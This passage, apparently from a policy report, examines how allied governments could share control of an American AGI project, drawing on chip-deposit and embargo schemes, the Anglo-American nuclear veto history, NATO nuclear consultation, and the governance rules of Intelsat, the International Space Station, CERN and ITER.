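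The United States could also train a new model outside the agreement. It would have the engineers, the training methods and at least half the chips, and nobody else would hold a share of the new model's key. Patell and Guest raise the same problem for an automatic kill switch, which would destroy or lock important American assets if the United States struck first. They speculate that the switch could also respond to attempts to build AI without one, but someone would still have to detect those attempts.

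### Chips as a forfeit

Patell and Guest propose keeping American chips abroad as a forfeit, which does not depend on controlling copies of a model. A deposit of money is less suitable because the holder must eventually return it, and an aggressive government could wait until then. The chips can stay abroad indefinitely because the United States can keep using them there.

It is hard to say how many chips would be enough. To deter an aggressive government without other penalties, the loss of the chips would have to be at least as large as V_D, the value of domination. The deposit would also matter less as the United States built more data centres at home. If it had 1 million chips abroad and 3 million at home, losing the foreign chips would remove a quarter of its computing power. If the number at home doubled each year while the number abroad stayed the same, the loss would fall to 14 per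 cent after one year and 8 per cent after two. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow over time.

They also consider whether the United States could take its chips back by force. The host country could destroy the chips as soon as it saw the United States attack another country, so the Americans would have to strike both at once, which is harder than attacking one. But the host might hesitate to provoke a country that had just shown its power, especially if it depended on American protection. A host that didn't need that protection might be tempted to seize the chips even without a breach.

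### Cutting off the supply of chips

The allies' threat to withhold chips and chipmaking machines has some force because no country can make frontier chips entirely by itself, as Aarne and Petrie note. Making them requires the Dutch machines and high-speed memory, most of which comes from South Korean companies. Governments could deliberately keep the industry spread out so that no member could leave an agreement without losing its supply.

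An embargo would not switch off the chips the United States already had. If the country's stock had been doubling every year, a year without new chips would leave it with half as many as it had expected, but as many as on the day the embargo began. If the government had broken its promise because it was a few months from AGI, those chips could be enough to get there. Stopping exports of Dutch chipmaking machines would take even longer to have an effect, because chip factories could keep using the machines they had. Stopping exports of South Korean memory would probably hurt sooner.

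Allies would therefore have to act on early signs of a breach, when the evidence was likely to be weak and an embargo would still be expensive for their own companies. They would also need help from Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips but would have no founder's vote to defend. The United States could retaliate, because it designs most of the world's AI chips, supplies important parts for the Dutch machines, and has troops defending South Korea and Japan.

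## What allies were given in American nuclear weapons

From August 1943 to January 1948, Britain held a veto over American use of the atomic bomb, because the United States had promised not to use it against any other country without British consent. Britain consented the one time the question arose, and later gave up the veto in negotiations that were largely about uranium. Since then, American allies have received information, been consulted and shared control of certain weapons, but none has had a veto over the whole arsenal.

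### The Quebec Agreement

In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in showing that a bomb was feasible. By early 1943 the American project was far larger, and its managers had stopped sharing much of their work. That February Winston Churchill asked Harry Hopkins, President Roosevelt's closest adviser, to restart cooperation, according to the State Department's *List of papers*. Roosevelt and Churchill settled the matter in Quebec on 19 August.

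The *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) refers to the bomb project by its British code name, Tube Alloys. The United States and Britain promised never to use the weapon against each other, not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent", and not to give others information about it unless both agreed. Churchill also accepted that the American president would decide Britain's share of any postwar commercial benefits, since the United States was bearing most of the cost.

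The promise on use bound both countries, although only the United States was close to having a bomb. A State Department official later told two senators that Britain had wanted the promise partly because it feared reprisals if the Americans used the bomb in a European war, according to *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*.

The agreement also set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. Canada had not signed the agreement, but Churchill suggested adding the Canadian minister C. D. Howe, and Roosevelt accepted, according to the Churchill Archives Centre (1943). The committee agreed on the programme of work, shared out scarce materials and settled disputes about what the agreement meant. It had no voting rule, and a vote might have tied anyway, with three Americans and three others. Its listed functions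 did not include consenting to the bomb's use, which was up to the two governments.

### What the British scientists learned

Members of the committee and their immediate technical advisers could learn about every part of the project. Other scientists had a right to exchange information only with people working on the same part of the research. The rules were strictest for the large plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs. The committee had to approve any sharing of information about their design, construction and operation, based on whether it would help finish the bomb sooner.

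Britain then scaled back its own bomb work and sent many of its best people to America, led by James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. About two dozen of them worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Rudolf Peierls and Klaus Fuchs helped with the calculations for the plutonium bomb, in which explosives crush a ball of the metal, and William Penney studied the effects of the blast. Others worked on uranium enrichment in California. But the Americans kept the British out of Hanford, the site in Washington State where reactors made the plutonium.

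The British scientists therefore went home knowing a great deal about how to design a bomb and much less about how to produce the material for one.

### Consent to the bombing of Japan

On 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test explosion, the Combined Policy Committee met at the Pentagon. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records that Field Marshal Wilson, a British member, said his government "concurred in the use of the T. A. weapon against Japan". The committee noted that both governments had agreed. Wilson added that Churchill might want to discuss it with President Truman when they met in Berlin later that month.

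At this meeting the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, also told the British members that he had advised Truman to judge the mood at the Berlin conference before telling Stalin anything about the bomb. If Stalin pressed for details, Stimson had suggested, Truman could decline to give them. The British could comment, but Stimson had already given the advice.

Britain probably could not have refused. Ten months earlier, Churchill and Roosevelt had initialled a note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, agreeing that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". Britain was also at war with Japan and depended heavily on American money and supplies. In his memoirs, Churchill recalled that nobody at the top had questioned using the bomb.

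If he had said no, he could not have enforced it. The bombs, aircraft and crews were all American. British scientists could have gone home in protest, but by July their work was nearly finished. Truman would have had to break a promise, but it was secret, so few people would have known. In Patell and Guest's terms, the penalty *m* was small. Truman later wrote that the final decision on where and when to use the bomb "was up to me" (quoted in the State Department's *Editor's Note*).

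Even so, American officials obtained Britain's consent and recorded it, which suggests that they took the promise seriously. The veto might have mattered more if Britain had objected, for example to a plan to bomb a European city, but no such case arose while the veto lasted.

### A secret promise and a new law

Roosevelt died in April 1945, and his successors knew little about what he had promised. The Hyde Park note said that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat until both countries agreed to end it. American officials did not have an authenticated copy, so Stimson had to ask the British for one. *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* shows that Churchill sent him a photograph of the document by trusted courier.

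In November 1945 Truman signed a new memorandum with Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill, and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King. It called for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. The governments soon disagreed about what this meant, according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Britain had decided to build reactors to make plutonium, and Attlee wanted American help. He argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was entitled to information in return. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. He said that nobody had told him it might include designs for plutonium plants, and that he had not signed it with that understanding.

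The Americans also worried about putting plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. Their legal objection was that the United Nations Charter requires members to register their treaties, so a new atomic agreement might have to become public. In April 1946 Britain proposed to avoid this by recording the terms of cooperation in the committee's minutes. The Americans answered that this would still change the Quebec Agreement, so they would have to report it.

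The Atomic Energy Act, which became law in August 1946, put atomic energy under civilian control in the United States and banned most sharing of atomic information with other countries, including Britain. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), so its members passed the act without knowing that it conflicted with a promise to an ally. They might have passed it anyway, but Britain's friends in Congress could hardly argue for an exception to honour the agreement when they did not know it existed.

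For a year and a half after the act, Britain still had the right to veto the use of American bombs, while it learned less and less about them.

### Trading the veto

Britain's remaining strength was uranium. The United States and Britain had bought ore jointly since 1944, mostly from the Belgian Congo, and in July 1946 they agreed to split new supplies equally. The American plants soon needed more than their half. The British had no large reactors yet, so by late 1947 they had stockpiled about 3,200 tons, enough to supply the American programme for some fifteen months.

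That November Robert Lovett, the second most senior official at the State Department, discussed the problem with two leading Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper. Both had learned about the promise on the bomb and wanted to end it. Forrestal, who was also there, noted that they wrongly thought it required Canada's consent as well as Britain's. Lovett proposed to scrap the promise and move most of the British ore across the Atlantic. Vandenberg approved, and said that if this failed he would feel obliged to propose conditions on American aid to Britain. Congress was then considering the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe, and Britain was desperately short of dollars.

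Lovett did not want to trade aid for uranium. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) records him saying that no British government could be expected to give up something so valuable for a sum that would barely help its finances. But he warned that Congress would probably try to force such a trade if the talks failed. When the full committee met on 10 December, Lovett told the British that the Americans had hurried the talks to keep the subject out of the congressional debate on aid, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947).

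The British negotiators arrived with instructions not to ship any ore, but they went home midway through the talks to consult and returned ready to agree. On 7 January 1948 the three governments adopted a modus vivendi, or temporary working arrangement. It cancelled the Quebec Agreement and gave the United States all the Congo's ore for two years, with British stocks to make up any shortfall. It took the form of committee minutes, which the Americans had rejected when Britain suggested using them in 1946. Lovett's lawyers advised that the arrangement did not need the Senate's approval.

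In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), Lovett told a congressional committee that the agreement had removed all the "embarrassing political provisions". He called the terms for sharing information "heavily loaded in our favor".

Britain kept its seats on the Combined Policy Committee and enough ore for its own reactors. It could also receive American information in nine agreed areas, as far as American law allowed. Weapons were not among them, according to the Northern Advocate's *Britain, Canada, U.S. Share Atomic Secrets* (1948), and Arneson acknowledges that the Americans shared less than Britain wanted. The end of the Quebec Agreement freed Britain from the president's control over its commercial use of atomic energy. It also meant that Britain would not need American consent to use a bomb of its own, because the promise to seek consent had bound both countries.

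The two countries had also formally cancelled their promise never to use the bomb against each other. This mattered little between close allies, but losing such a promise would matter much more to a rival.

### Truman's word

In November 1950, during the Korean War, Truman told reporters that the use of the bomb was under active consideration. Attlee flew to Washington. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (1950) records that Truman told Attlee on 7 December that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing. Truman refused, saying that writing down a man's word did not make it any better.

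This promise to consult gave Britain less than the Quebec Agreement had, because a president can consult an ally and then ignore its advice. Even this promise did not last. Truman's advisers had recommended beforehand against any commitment that would restrict American action. The day after Truman made it, Lovett, by then at the Defense Department, reminded him how hard senators had pushed to remove Britain's right of consent. The president's aides drafted a weaker public statement saying only that he hoped never to use the bomb and wished to keep Attlee informed.

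The Americans then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes of the meeting. British officials removed it from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own files. In a later dispute, the two governments would have had different records of what the president had said.

### Back in the partnership

Britain recovered American cooperation by building its own weapons, though it had nearly agreed not to build them. In December 1949 negotiators drafted a deal in which the United States would share its research and Britain and Canada would give up any plans to make bombs, according to a newspaper report, *Partnership In Atomic Weapons*. Britain again had ore to bargain with, because it had not used its right to half of the joint supply.

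Those talks collapsed early in 1950 after Klaus Fuchs confessed that he had been spying for the Soviet Union. At Los Alamos he had learned how the plutonium bomb worked and passed on the details. Donald Maclean, the British diplomat who helped write the Combined Policy Committee's minutes in 1947, was also a Soviet agent. Although the United States had admitted only close allies, Soviet agents had gained access to both the laboratory and the committee's meetings.

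Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952, with Penney in charge, and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which made Americans much keener to pool scientific work with their allies. Congress changed the law in 1958 so that the United States could share weapon designs with an ally that had already made substantial progress, a condition only Britain met. The two countries signed a defence agreement that July, and Britain was soon building a warhead based on an American design.

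Britain had to show that it could build nuclear weapons without American secrets before the United States would share them. The 1958 agreement, which is still in force, has lasted longer than the wartime promise because Congress had passed a law to allow it. The agreement gave Britain information and materials but did not restore its veto.

Other allies got less. The opening lines of Canada's own 1959 agreement justify sharing by citing the two countries' "substantial and material contributions to their mutual defense", according to the Government of Canada (1959). An American policy of the early 1950s listed what no foreign government should learn, including how to make the weapons, how many there were and where they were. The one exception on location was that the United States could say where it wanted to put weapons if it needed a country's permission, according to the State Department's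 *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs*.

### Consultation in NATO

By the early 1960s the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe to defend its NATO allies. A war fought with them could have destroyed the countries they were meant to protect. *Nuclear Arms* (The Press, 1962) reports that European governments wanted some control over the weapons and guarantees that the United States would not withdraw them unilaterally.

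The allies had little information about American nuclear weapons. Under a NATO agreement of the mid-1950s, the United States decided who in allied governments could see the atomic information it provided and how far they could pass it on, according to the text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1956). In May 1962, NATO ministers meeting in Athens agreed on procedures for all members to exchange information about the role of nuclear weapons in their defence (NATO, 1962). They also adopted guidelines under which the United States would consult its allies before using the weapons, if time and circumstances allowed.

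The qualification matters because a nuclear attack might leave only minutes to respond. The British defence minister, Harold Watkinson, told Parliament that month that the American president had the final decision over all American weapons but was pledged to consult "as far as it is possible in the time available". The Labour MP Tom Driberg asked whether this meant a joint decision. Watkinson answered that a joint decision was required only for American aircraft using bases in Britain, according to Hansard (1962), the official record of Parliament.

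Britain had more leverage over American bombers based on its territory than over those that took off from Nebraska, because in an extreme case it could try to block the British runways.

Some European governments hoped for a jointly owned nuclear force. In May 1965 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, instead proposed a committee of defence ministers to study how allies could take more part in nuclear planning. His proposal led to the Nuclear Planning Group, which first met in Washington in April 1967 with seven members: the United States, Britain, Canada, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group*, the group's creation marked a move from allied ownership and control of nuclear forces towards consultation.

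Members of the group discuss policy in peacetime, such as which weapons to keep in Europe and when NATO might use them. This gives allies a chance to influence plans years before a crisis. NATO says the group played an indispensable part in cutting the number of types of nuclear weapon in Europe from eleven in 1971 to one by 2017, though the end of the Cold War surely contributed more. A West German minister could learn how the Americans planned to defend his country and object to the plan, but he could not stop the president from carrying it out.

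### Two keys

Some allies also got physical control of part of a weapon. Between 1959 and 1963 the United States kept 60 Thor missiles in eastern England under a two-key system. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either officer could prevent a nuclear attack by refusing to use his key. The United States made similar arrangements for missiles in Italy and Turkey.

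The United States still keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in several European countries, including Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, for allied aircraft to carry in a war. American troops guard the bombs, and only the American president can authorize their use. But an allied government also has to order its own pilots to fly.

Dual control gives an ally a veto that does not depend on the president keeping his word, but only over weapons that need the ally's help. If the Dutch government grounded its aircraft, the United States could still attack the same target with a submarine-launched missile. Dual control also restrains the ally at least as much as the United States, since no ally can use the American bombs by itself.

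Allies that hosted data centres under MacAskill's plan would face the same limit. The Dutch could stop the machines on their territory from being used in a cyberattack, but not those in the United States.

### Using the record for AI

Supporters of foreign seats can argue that Britain's veto was a real constraint while it lasted. American officials asked for Britain's consent before bombing Japan, and senators thought the veto restrictive enough to insist on its removal. Sceptics can answer that Britain never used the veto to stop anything and that its role in the project shrank as soon as the war ended.

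A partner's influence depends on how much it needs the host, as well as how much the host needs it. In 1947 the United States badly needed uranium held by Britain, but Britain still lost its veto because it needed American aid even more. The same could happen to an ally that supplied an AI project with chips or chipmaking machines but relied on American troops for its defence. Timing also worked against Britain, because it contributed most before the bomb was finished and the veto could only matter afterwards.

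Secrecy also weakened the Quebec Agreement. The British government did not publish it until 1954, according to the UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943). If Congress openly approved an ally's seat, the seat would be harder to forget and more embarrassing to remove. Congress could still override the commitment, because under American law a new statute can override an earlier treaty, but it would have to do so knowingly.

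The nuclear record is a poor guide to AI in several ways. Dropping a nuclear bomb is rare, and the whole world notices. An AI system might do millions of tasks a day for the American government, too many for an ally to consent to each one. An agreement would have to name the particular uses that require consent, such as attacks on another country's power grid, and the ally might never find out that such an attack had taken place.

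Britain also had time to recover. It went about twelve years without American weapons secrets, and in that time it built a bomb using what its scientists had learned at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union had already ended the American monopoly by testing its first bomb in 1949. An ally shut out of an AI project might have less time. If the project gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage within two or three years, the ally's own programme would come too late to win back its place.

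The biggest difference may be what the partner feared. Britain worried that American bombs would draw it into a war but had little fear that the United States would use them against it, so the Quebec promise not to attack each other was easy to make and to believe. A Chinese government seeking the same promise about AI would have far more reason to doubt it, and the Anglo-American record gives little evidence of how to make such a promise credible to a rival.

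## How foreign seats work in joint scientific and technical bodies

Governments have shared control of civilian technology far more often than of nuclear weapons, and four cases are useful comparisons for an AI project. Intelsat ran the first global network of communications satellites. The International Space Station has had American and Russian crews since 2000. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven members are building in southern France. CERN and ITER belonged to several governments from the start. Intelsat and the space station began as American plans that the United States then opened to other countries, which is also how foreign governments would join an American AI project.

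### Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that the country chose a shared network largely for propaganda. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space but was behind in communications satellites, so a network that reached poor countries would give the United States a quick success. The likely alternative was a monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T, which had little reason to serve those countries. In 1962 Congress provided for a private company, Comsat, to build a global system with other nations. Telephone companies and other carriers got half the shares and the public got the rest. The president appointed three of the fifteen directors.

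Congress acted before American officials had discussed the idea with any other government. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

The August 1964 *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave each member a quota, which was both its percentage of the costs and its number of votes. A quota of 1.5 per cent earned a seat on the governing committee, and smaller members could pool their quotas to share one. The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic. Including domestic calls, such as those between Hawaii and the mainland, raised the American quota. Comsat, which signed for the United States, had 61.0 per cent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each,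 and the Vatican 0.05. During the first nine months, a country that had signed but not yet ratified could send an observer, who could speak but not vote.

MacAskill and Hadshar put the initial American share at 60.1 per cent, which looks like a slip for the 61.0 in the agreement's annex. Newcomers could take up to 17 per cent of the total, with everyone else's quota shrinking in proportion. This would have reduced an initial American share of 61.0 per cent to no less than 50.6, close to the minimum of 50.5 they give. If the share had started at 60.1, it could have fallen to 49.9 and the United States would have lost its majority.

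A simple majority decided ordinary business, so Comsat could settle it alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed the largest member's votes plus 12.5 more. They included the type of satellite, the main budget items, large contracts, launches and Comsat's own fee. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so the United States always needed some European support for these decisions. But the allies needed more than 26.5 of their combined 39 votes to block one. Britain, France and West Germany together had only 20.6, so they also needed votes from smaller members.

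The negotiators also planned for deadlock. If the committee had not agreed after sixty days on a launch, a large contract, a budget item or the type of satellite for the first global network, the requirement fell from 12.5 extra votes to 8.5, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan had together. Europe could therefore delay the network but not stop it. In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

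Comsat also managed the system, choosing the contractors, signing the contracts and operating the satellites, though the committee had to approve any contract over $500,000. Comsat had to give the committee any information a representative needed to do the job. Members could nominate technicians to help assess designs. They could also use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system. They had no right to anything about launching or about rockets, which can carry nuclear warheads as well as satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar's description of this as free access to all inventions and technical data is therefore too broad.

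The United States had to promise to renegotiate these favourable terms in order to get them. Everyone expected other countries to catch up technically and bargain harder later. The United States cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and need only simple ground stations. Once it had got its way on those, it could accept losing some influence.

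Talks on a permanent agreement began in 1969 and took more than two years. INTELSAT (1971), in force from 1973, capped any governor's votes at 40 per cent and divided the excess equally among the others. If the United States was entitled to half the votes on a board of twenty, each other governor gained about half a percentage point. If the governors were not unanimous, a substantive decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. Seventeen governors out of twenty could now overrule the United States, which needed three other governors to block a decision. Comsat stayed on as a contractor for six years and then handed over to Intelsat's own staff.

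The United States still had power outside Intelsat because it controlled the rockets. In 1965 a presidential directive barred American launches of communications satellites that did not belong to Intelsat. When France and West Germany needed an American rocket for their own satellite, Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it in 1974 only after they promised not to use it commercially. Europe responded by developing its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat, and in 2001 Intelsat became a private company.

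### The International Space Station

In January 1984 Reagan told NASA to build a space station and invited allies to take part. Canada, Japan and a group of European governments signed an agreement with the United States in 1988, and in December 1993 the partners invited Russia to join. The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces the 1998 agreement that replaced the 1988 one. It has five partners, counting the European governments as one. The United States has the "lead role" in management, and the partners aim to decide by consensus.

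NASA's separate memoranda with the other agencies set out what happens when there is no consensus. Under NASA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) with the Russian Space Agency, a board of all five agencies, chaired by NASA, coordinates the running of the station. If the board cannot agree in the time available, the chair may decide. NASA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) with the European Space Agency has almost the same wording, so Russia, a former enemy, got the same terms on this point as America's allies.

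NASA's power to decide is limited. A partner that objects can ask for consultations, and it need not carry out the decision on its own part of the station until they end. The chair also cannot take away rights that the memoranda give a partner, or settle questions that are mainly political. If the partners disagree about one of those, they can only use the procedures for consultation and settling disputes. The Russian memorandum gives two examples that the European one leaves out: whether an outsider may use part of the station and whether a proposed use is peaceful.

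Russia could block NASA from letting a Chinese company use an American laboratory on the International Space Station, because use by non-partners requires consensus among the partners. But each partner judges whether a use of its own modules is peaceful, so Russia could not veto a Pentagon experiment in an American module if the United States judged the experiment peaceful.

The partners in the International Space Station learn a good deal about each other's equipment because the parts have to fit together. Russia has a seat on the NASA board that controls the station's design, and NASA has one on the Russian equivalent. Each agency also keeps staff in the other's country and takes part in some of its technical reviews. But no partner has to hand over data if its own laws forbid it.

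The station's design has probably done more than the voting rules to keep the partners together. Russian engines and fuel maintain its orbit, while American solar panels provide much of the power. Harvard Business School's *The International Space Station* points out that the United States became even more dependent on Russia when it decided to retire the Space Shuttle with no other way of its own to carry Americans to the station. From 2011 to 2020, American astronauts could get there only on Russian spacecraft. The price of a seat was a little over $20 million in 2006 and eventually reached about $90 million.

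When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA cut off most contact with the Russian government but made an exception for the International Space Station. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the head of the Russian space agency asked who would stop the station from falling on America or Europe if cooperation ended. In July of that year, his successor said Russia would leave after 2024. But NASA and the Russian agency had just agreed to carry each other's crew members, and in 2023 Russia committed to staying until 2028.

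Mutual dependence kept the International Space Station going, but it did not restrain either government elsewhere. Russia still invaded Ukraine, and the United States still imposed sanctions. This weakens the hope that a seat on an AI project will protect its holder, because other governments most fear what the host might do outside the project.

China has never been a partner in the International Space Station. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special approval, and China built its own station, which has had crews since 2021.

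### CERN

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, and it now has 25 members. Each has one vote on the council, whatever it pays, so Germany, which provides about a fifth of the budget, has the same vote as Serbia. The host countries, France and Switzerland, get no extra votes. Most decisions need only a simple majority. The council appoints a director-general, who runs the laboratory with an international staff.

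CERN's council holds open, restricted and closed sessions (CERN, 2023). Anyone can attend an open session. Observer states can attend a restricted session only for agreed items and cannot attend a closed one. Associate members, which pay less than full members and have no vote, can attend all of a restricted session but not a closed one. Ireland became an associate in 2025 and can also send representatives to the finance and scientific policy committees, according to AlphaGalileo's *Ireland to become an Associate Member State of CERN*.

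Every CERN Council paper starts out confidential and goes only to people entitled to attend the session it concerns, so a country's access to papers depends on which sessions it can attend. Papers about CERN's relations with particular countries normally stay confidential, so an observer country may never see what the members write about it.

Japan had to contribute at least 25 million Swiss francs to gain observer status for a major upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main particle accelerator (CERN, 2024). It had promised parts worth 23 million, so its accelerator laboratory added 2 million in cash. Approval then required a two-thirds vote of all council members, and the council gave it in a closed session. Japan may attend and speak when the council discusses the upgrade, but it may not vote, and its seat expires when the upgraded machine stops operating. According to CERN's *Non-Member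 State Relations*, the United States can also attend restricted sessions about the collider and its upgrade.

Russia was also an observer until the council suspended its status on 8 March 2022, twelve days after the invasion of Ukraine, according to CERN. As an observer, Russia had no vote on the suspension. On 25 March the council also suspended the observer status of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international centre near Moscow. CERN and JINR had granted each other observer status in 2014, in a resolution that the CERN council passed unanimously, according to JINR's *Observer Status* (2014).

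Ending the scientific work took much longer, because Russian institutes had people and equipment in CERN's experiments. The council let CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia run until it expired on 30 November 2024. Hundreds of scientists at Russian institutes then lost their access, although some had already moved to institutes in other countries. CERN kept its cooperation agreement with JINR despite Ukrainian objections. In late 2025, JINR's observer status was still suspended, and Russia was no longer among the observers listed in Control Design's *Ireland becomes associate member state of CERN*.

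### ITER

ITER grew out of a proposal for joint fusion research that Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev backed at their 1985 summit. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and Europe began designing a reactor together. By 1998 the expected cost was about $10 billion and Congress would no longer pay, so the United States withdrew. The others designed a smaller reactor that would cost about half as much. In early 2003 the United States rejoined the talks and China joined. South Korea followed later that year and India in 2005. All seven members, with Europe counting as one, signed the ITER Agreement in 2006.

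Europe hosts ITER and bears about 45 per cent of the construction cost, while the other six members bear about 9 per cent each. Members make around nine-tenths of their contributions in kind, sending parts instead of money. Each wants its own companies to learn how to make the difficult parts, so they sometimes divide up a job that one factory could do. For example, Europe made ten of the magnets that surround the reactor chamber and Japan made nine. For its 9 per cent, each member gets the right to use the project's inventions for fusion research. But building the reactor this way is slow and makes mistakes harder to fix, and in 2024 ITER postponed the start of its research programme to 2034.

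Each member of the ITER fusion project can send up to four representatives to its council, which appoints a director-general to run the project. The most important decisions must be unanimous. On others, if the members cannot reach consensus, they hold a vote weighted to reflect their contributions. Decisions on safety and licensing also need Europe's consent, because the reactor has to comply with French law. Some non-members, such as Australia and Kazakhstan, have technical cooperation agreements but no seat on the council.

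The agreement makes leaving difficult. The host has no right to withdraw, and the other members had to wait ten years before they could give notice. A member that leaves must still pay its share of construction.

ITER has survived several disputes. From 2003 to 2005 its members disagreed over whether to build it in France or Japan. The United States and South Korea supported Japan, while Russia and China supported France. Japan accepted the French site in return for a fifth of the staff posts and the right to choose the first director-general. Congress cut the American contribution for 2008 from the $160 million requested to about $11 million, but the United States remained a member.

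Russia kept its seat at ITER after the invasion of Ukraine and went on delivering parts, including a magnet nine metres across that reached France in February 2023. ITER had more to lose than CERN by expelling Russia, because Russia was a full member and was making parts that the reactor could not run without.

| Body | Who sits | Votes | What observers get | Who manages | What happened under strain |
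|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Members with a large enough share, alone or in groups | By share; United States 61.0% in 1964, capped at 40% from 1973 | In the first nine months, signatories awaiting ratification could speak | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff | Allies gained votes; the United States restricted rival satellites |
| Space station | Five partners | Consensus, or NASA decides technical questions | No separate observers; partners exchange staff and join reviews | NASA overall; each partner runs its own parts | Russia and the United States stayed after 2014 and 2022 |
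| CERN | 25 members | One each | Open sessions and agreed items in restricted ones | Director-general and international staff | Russia suspended in 2022; cooperation ended in 2024 |
| ITER | Seven members | Unanimity on some matters; otherwise consensus, then weighted votes | No council seat for outside partners | Director-general, with members making most parts | The United States left and returned; Russia stayed after 2022 |

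### How far the comparison holds

None of these bodies controlled a technology that its host thought could decide a war. Where a body's work came close to such a technology, its members left the dangerous part out. Intelsat did not share rocket technology, and its 1971 agreement did not apply to separate satellites for national security. CERN's convention forbids military work and requires the lab to make its results public. An AI project would be much harder to divide in this way, because one model can serve both civilian and military users.

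MacAskill and Hadshar accept that AGI would matter more in war than satellites did, but they think an "Intelsat for AGI" would still be feasible with a small membership, perhaps only the Five Eyes countries, because those governments already trust one another with secrets. They also suggest that AI might one day monitor whether anyone was using the project's models for military purposes, which could help reassure a rival that trusted the monitor.

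CERN and ITER are also poor guides because no member of either had an established lead to give up. The members mostly needed to share the costs of something none of them had built. A national AI project would already have models, staff and secrets, so the United States would be giving foreigners power over things it had controlled alone.

Intelsat and the space station are closer comparisons. In both, the United States kept the management and gave itself enough power to win most disagreements at first. But it brought in foreign governments early enough for them to influence the design. The Intelsat agreement came eight months before the first launch, and Russia's invitation came five years before the station's first module reached orbit. On an AI project, foreign governments might arrive after the developers had decided how to train the model and whose instructions it should follow.

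The United States also had less to lose at Intelsat, where losing a vote might mean getting a satellite it didn't want. If it were outvoted on whether to deploy AGI, it might lose its lead over China, or believe that it would. MacAskill and Hadshar note that Washington may be unwilling to trade away future influence if it expects its dominance to grow. The Intelsat bargain depended on the United States expecting its dominance to shrink.

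Allies have more to bargain with in AI than European governments had in 1964, when they could offer little technology that the United States lacked. MacAskill and Hadshar think this could win allies better terms, though it could also slow the negotiations.

### Rules that an AI project could borrow

Intelsat's voting threshold fell after sixty days, and a similar rule would suit AI well. A decision to release a model might need votes from six of nine founders at first and only five after two weeks. Allies could then force a delay to examine the model, but a small group could not block the release forever. Sixty days was short for a satellite programme, but an AI competitor could release a new model in that time, so the length of the delay would matter a great deal.

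The cap on votes is also easy to copy. If only the founders voted in MacAskill's plan, a 40 per cent cap would cut the American share from 78 per cent to 40 and give the other 38 points to the eight allies. Intelsat's alternative rule, which let all but three governors pass a decision whatever their votes, would allow six founders to overrule the United States. Washington would certainly not accept this at the beginning. It might agree to a cap that took effect later, as it effectively did at Intelsat, but that would protect nobody if AGI arrived before then.

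An AI project could adopt the space station's rule that the chair may settle technical questions but not political ones. The American chair could then choose a cooling system or approve a security fix without waiting for nine governments, but could not decide alone to let an army use the model. People would argue about which category a decision belonged to, so the agreement would need to list the political questions in advance and forbid action on them until the partners agreed. Otherwise, the United States could go ahead while consultations continued.

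A partner's right to refuse to carry out a disputed decision on its own equipment would also apply to data centres abroad. The United States could still run a model at home over a partner's objections, just as NASA may go ahead with a disputed design decision on its own modules.

The mutual dependence that has kept Russia and the United States working together on the International Space Station would be much harder to reproduce in an AI project. The station constantly needs fuel, power and crew transport, so a partner that stops helping does immediate damage. A chip embargo would work much more slowly. Allies would have more leverage if they supplied something the project has to keep buying, such as replacement parts for chipmaking machines, rather than a single delivery of hardware, though the American government could stockpile supplies before breaking the agreement.

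Allies would like ITER's rules that the host cannot withdraw and that a member must pay its share even after leaving. These rules work partly because Europe, the host, has a half-built reactor that is of little use without the other members' parts. An American government that took over an AI project would have a working model, so having to pay for leaving would hardly deter it.

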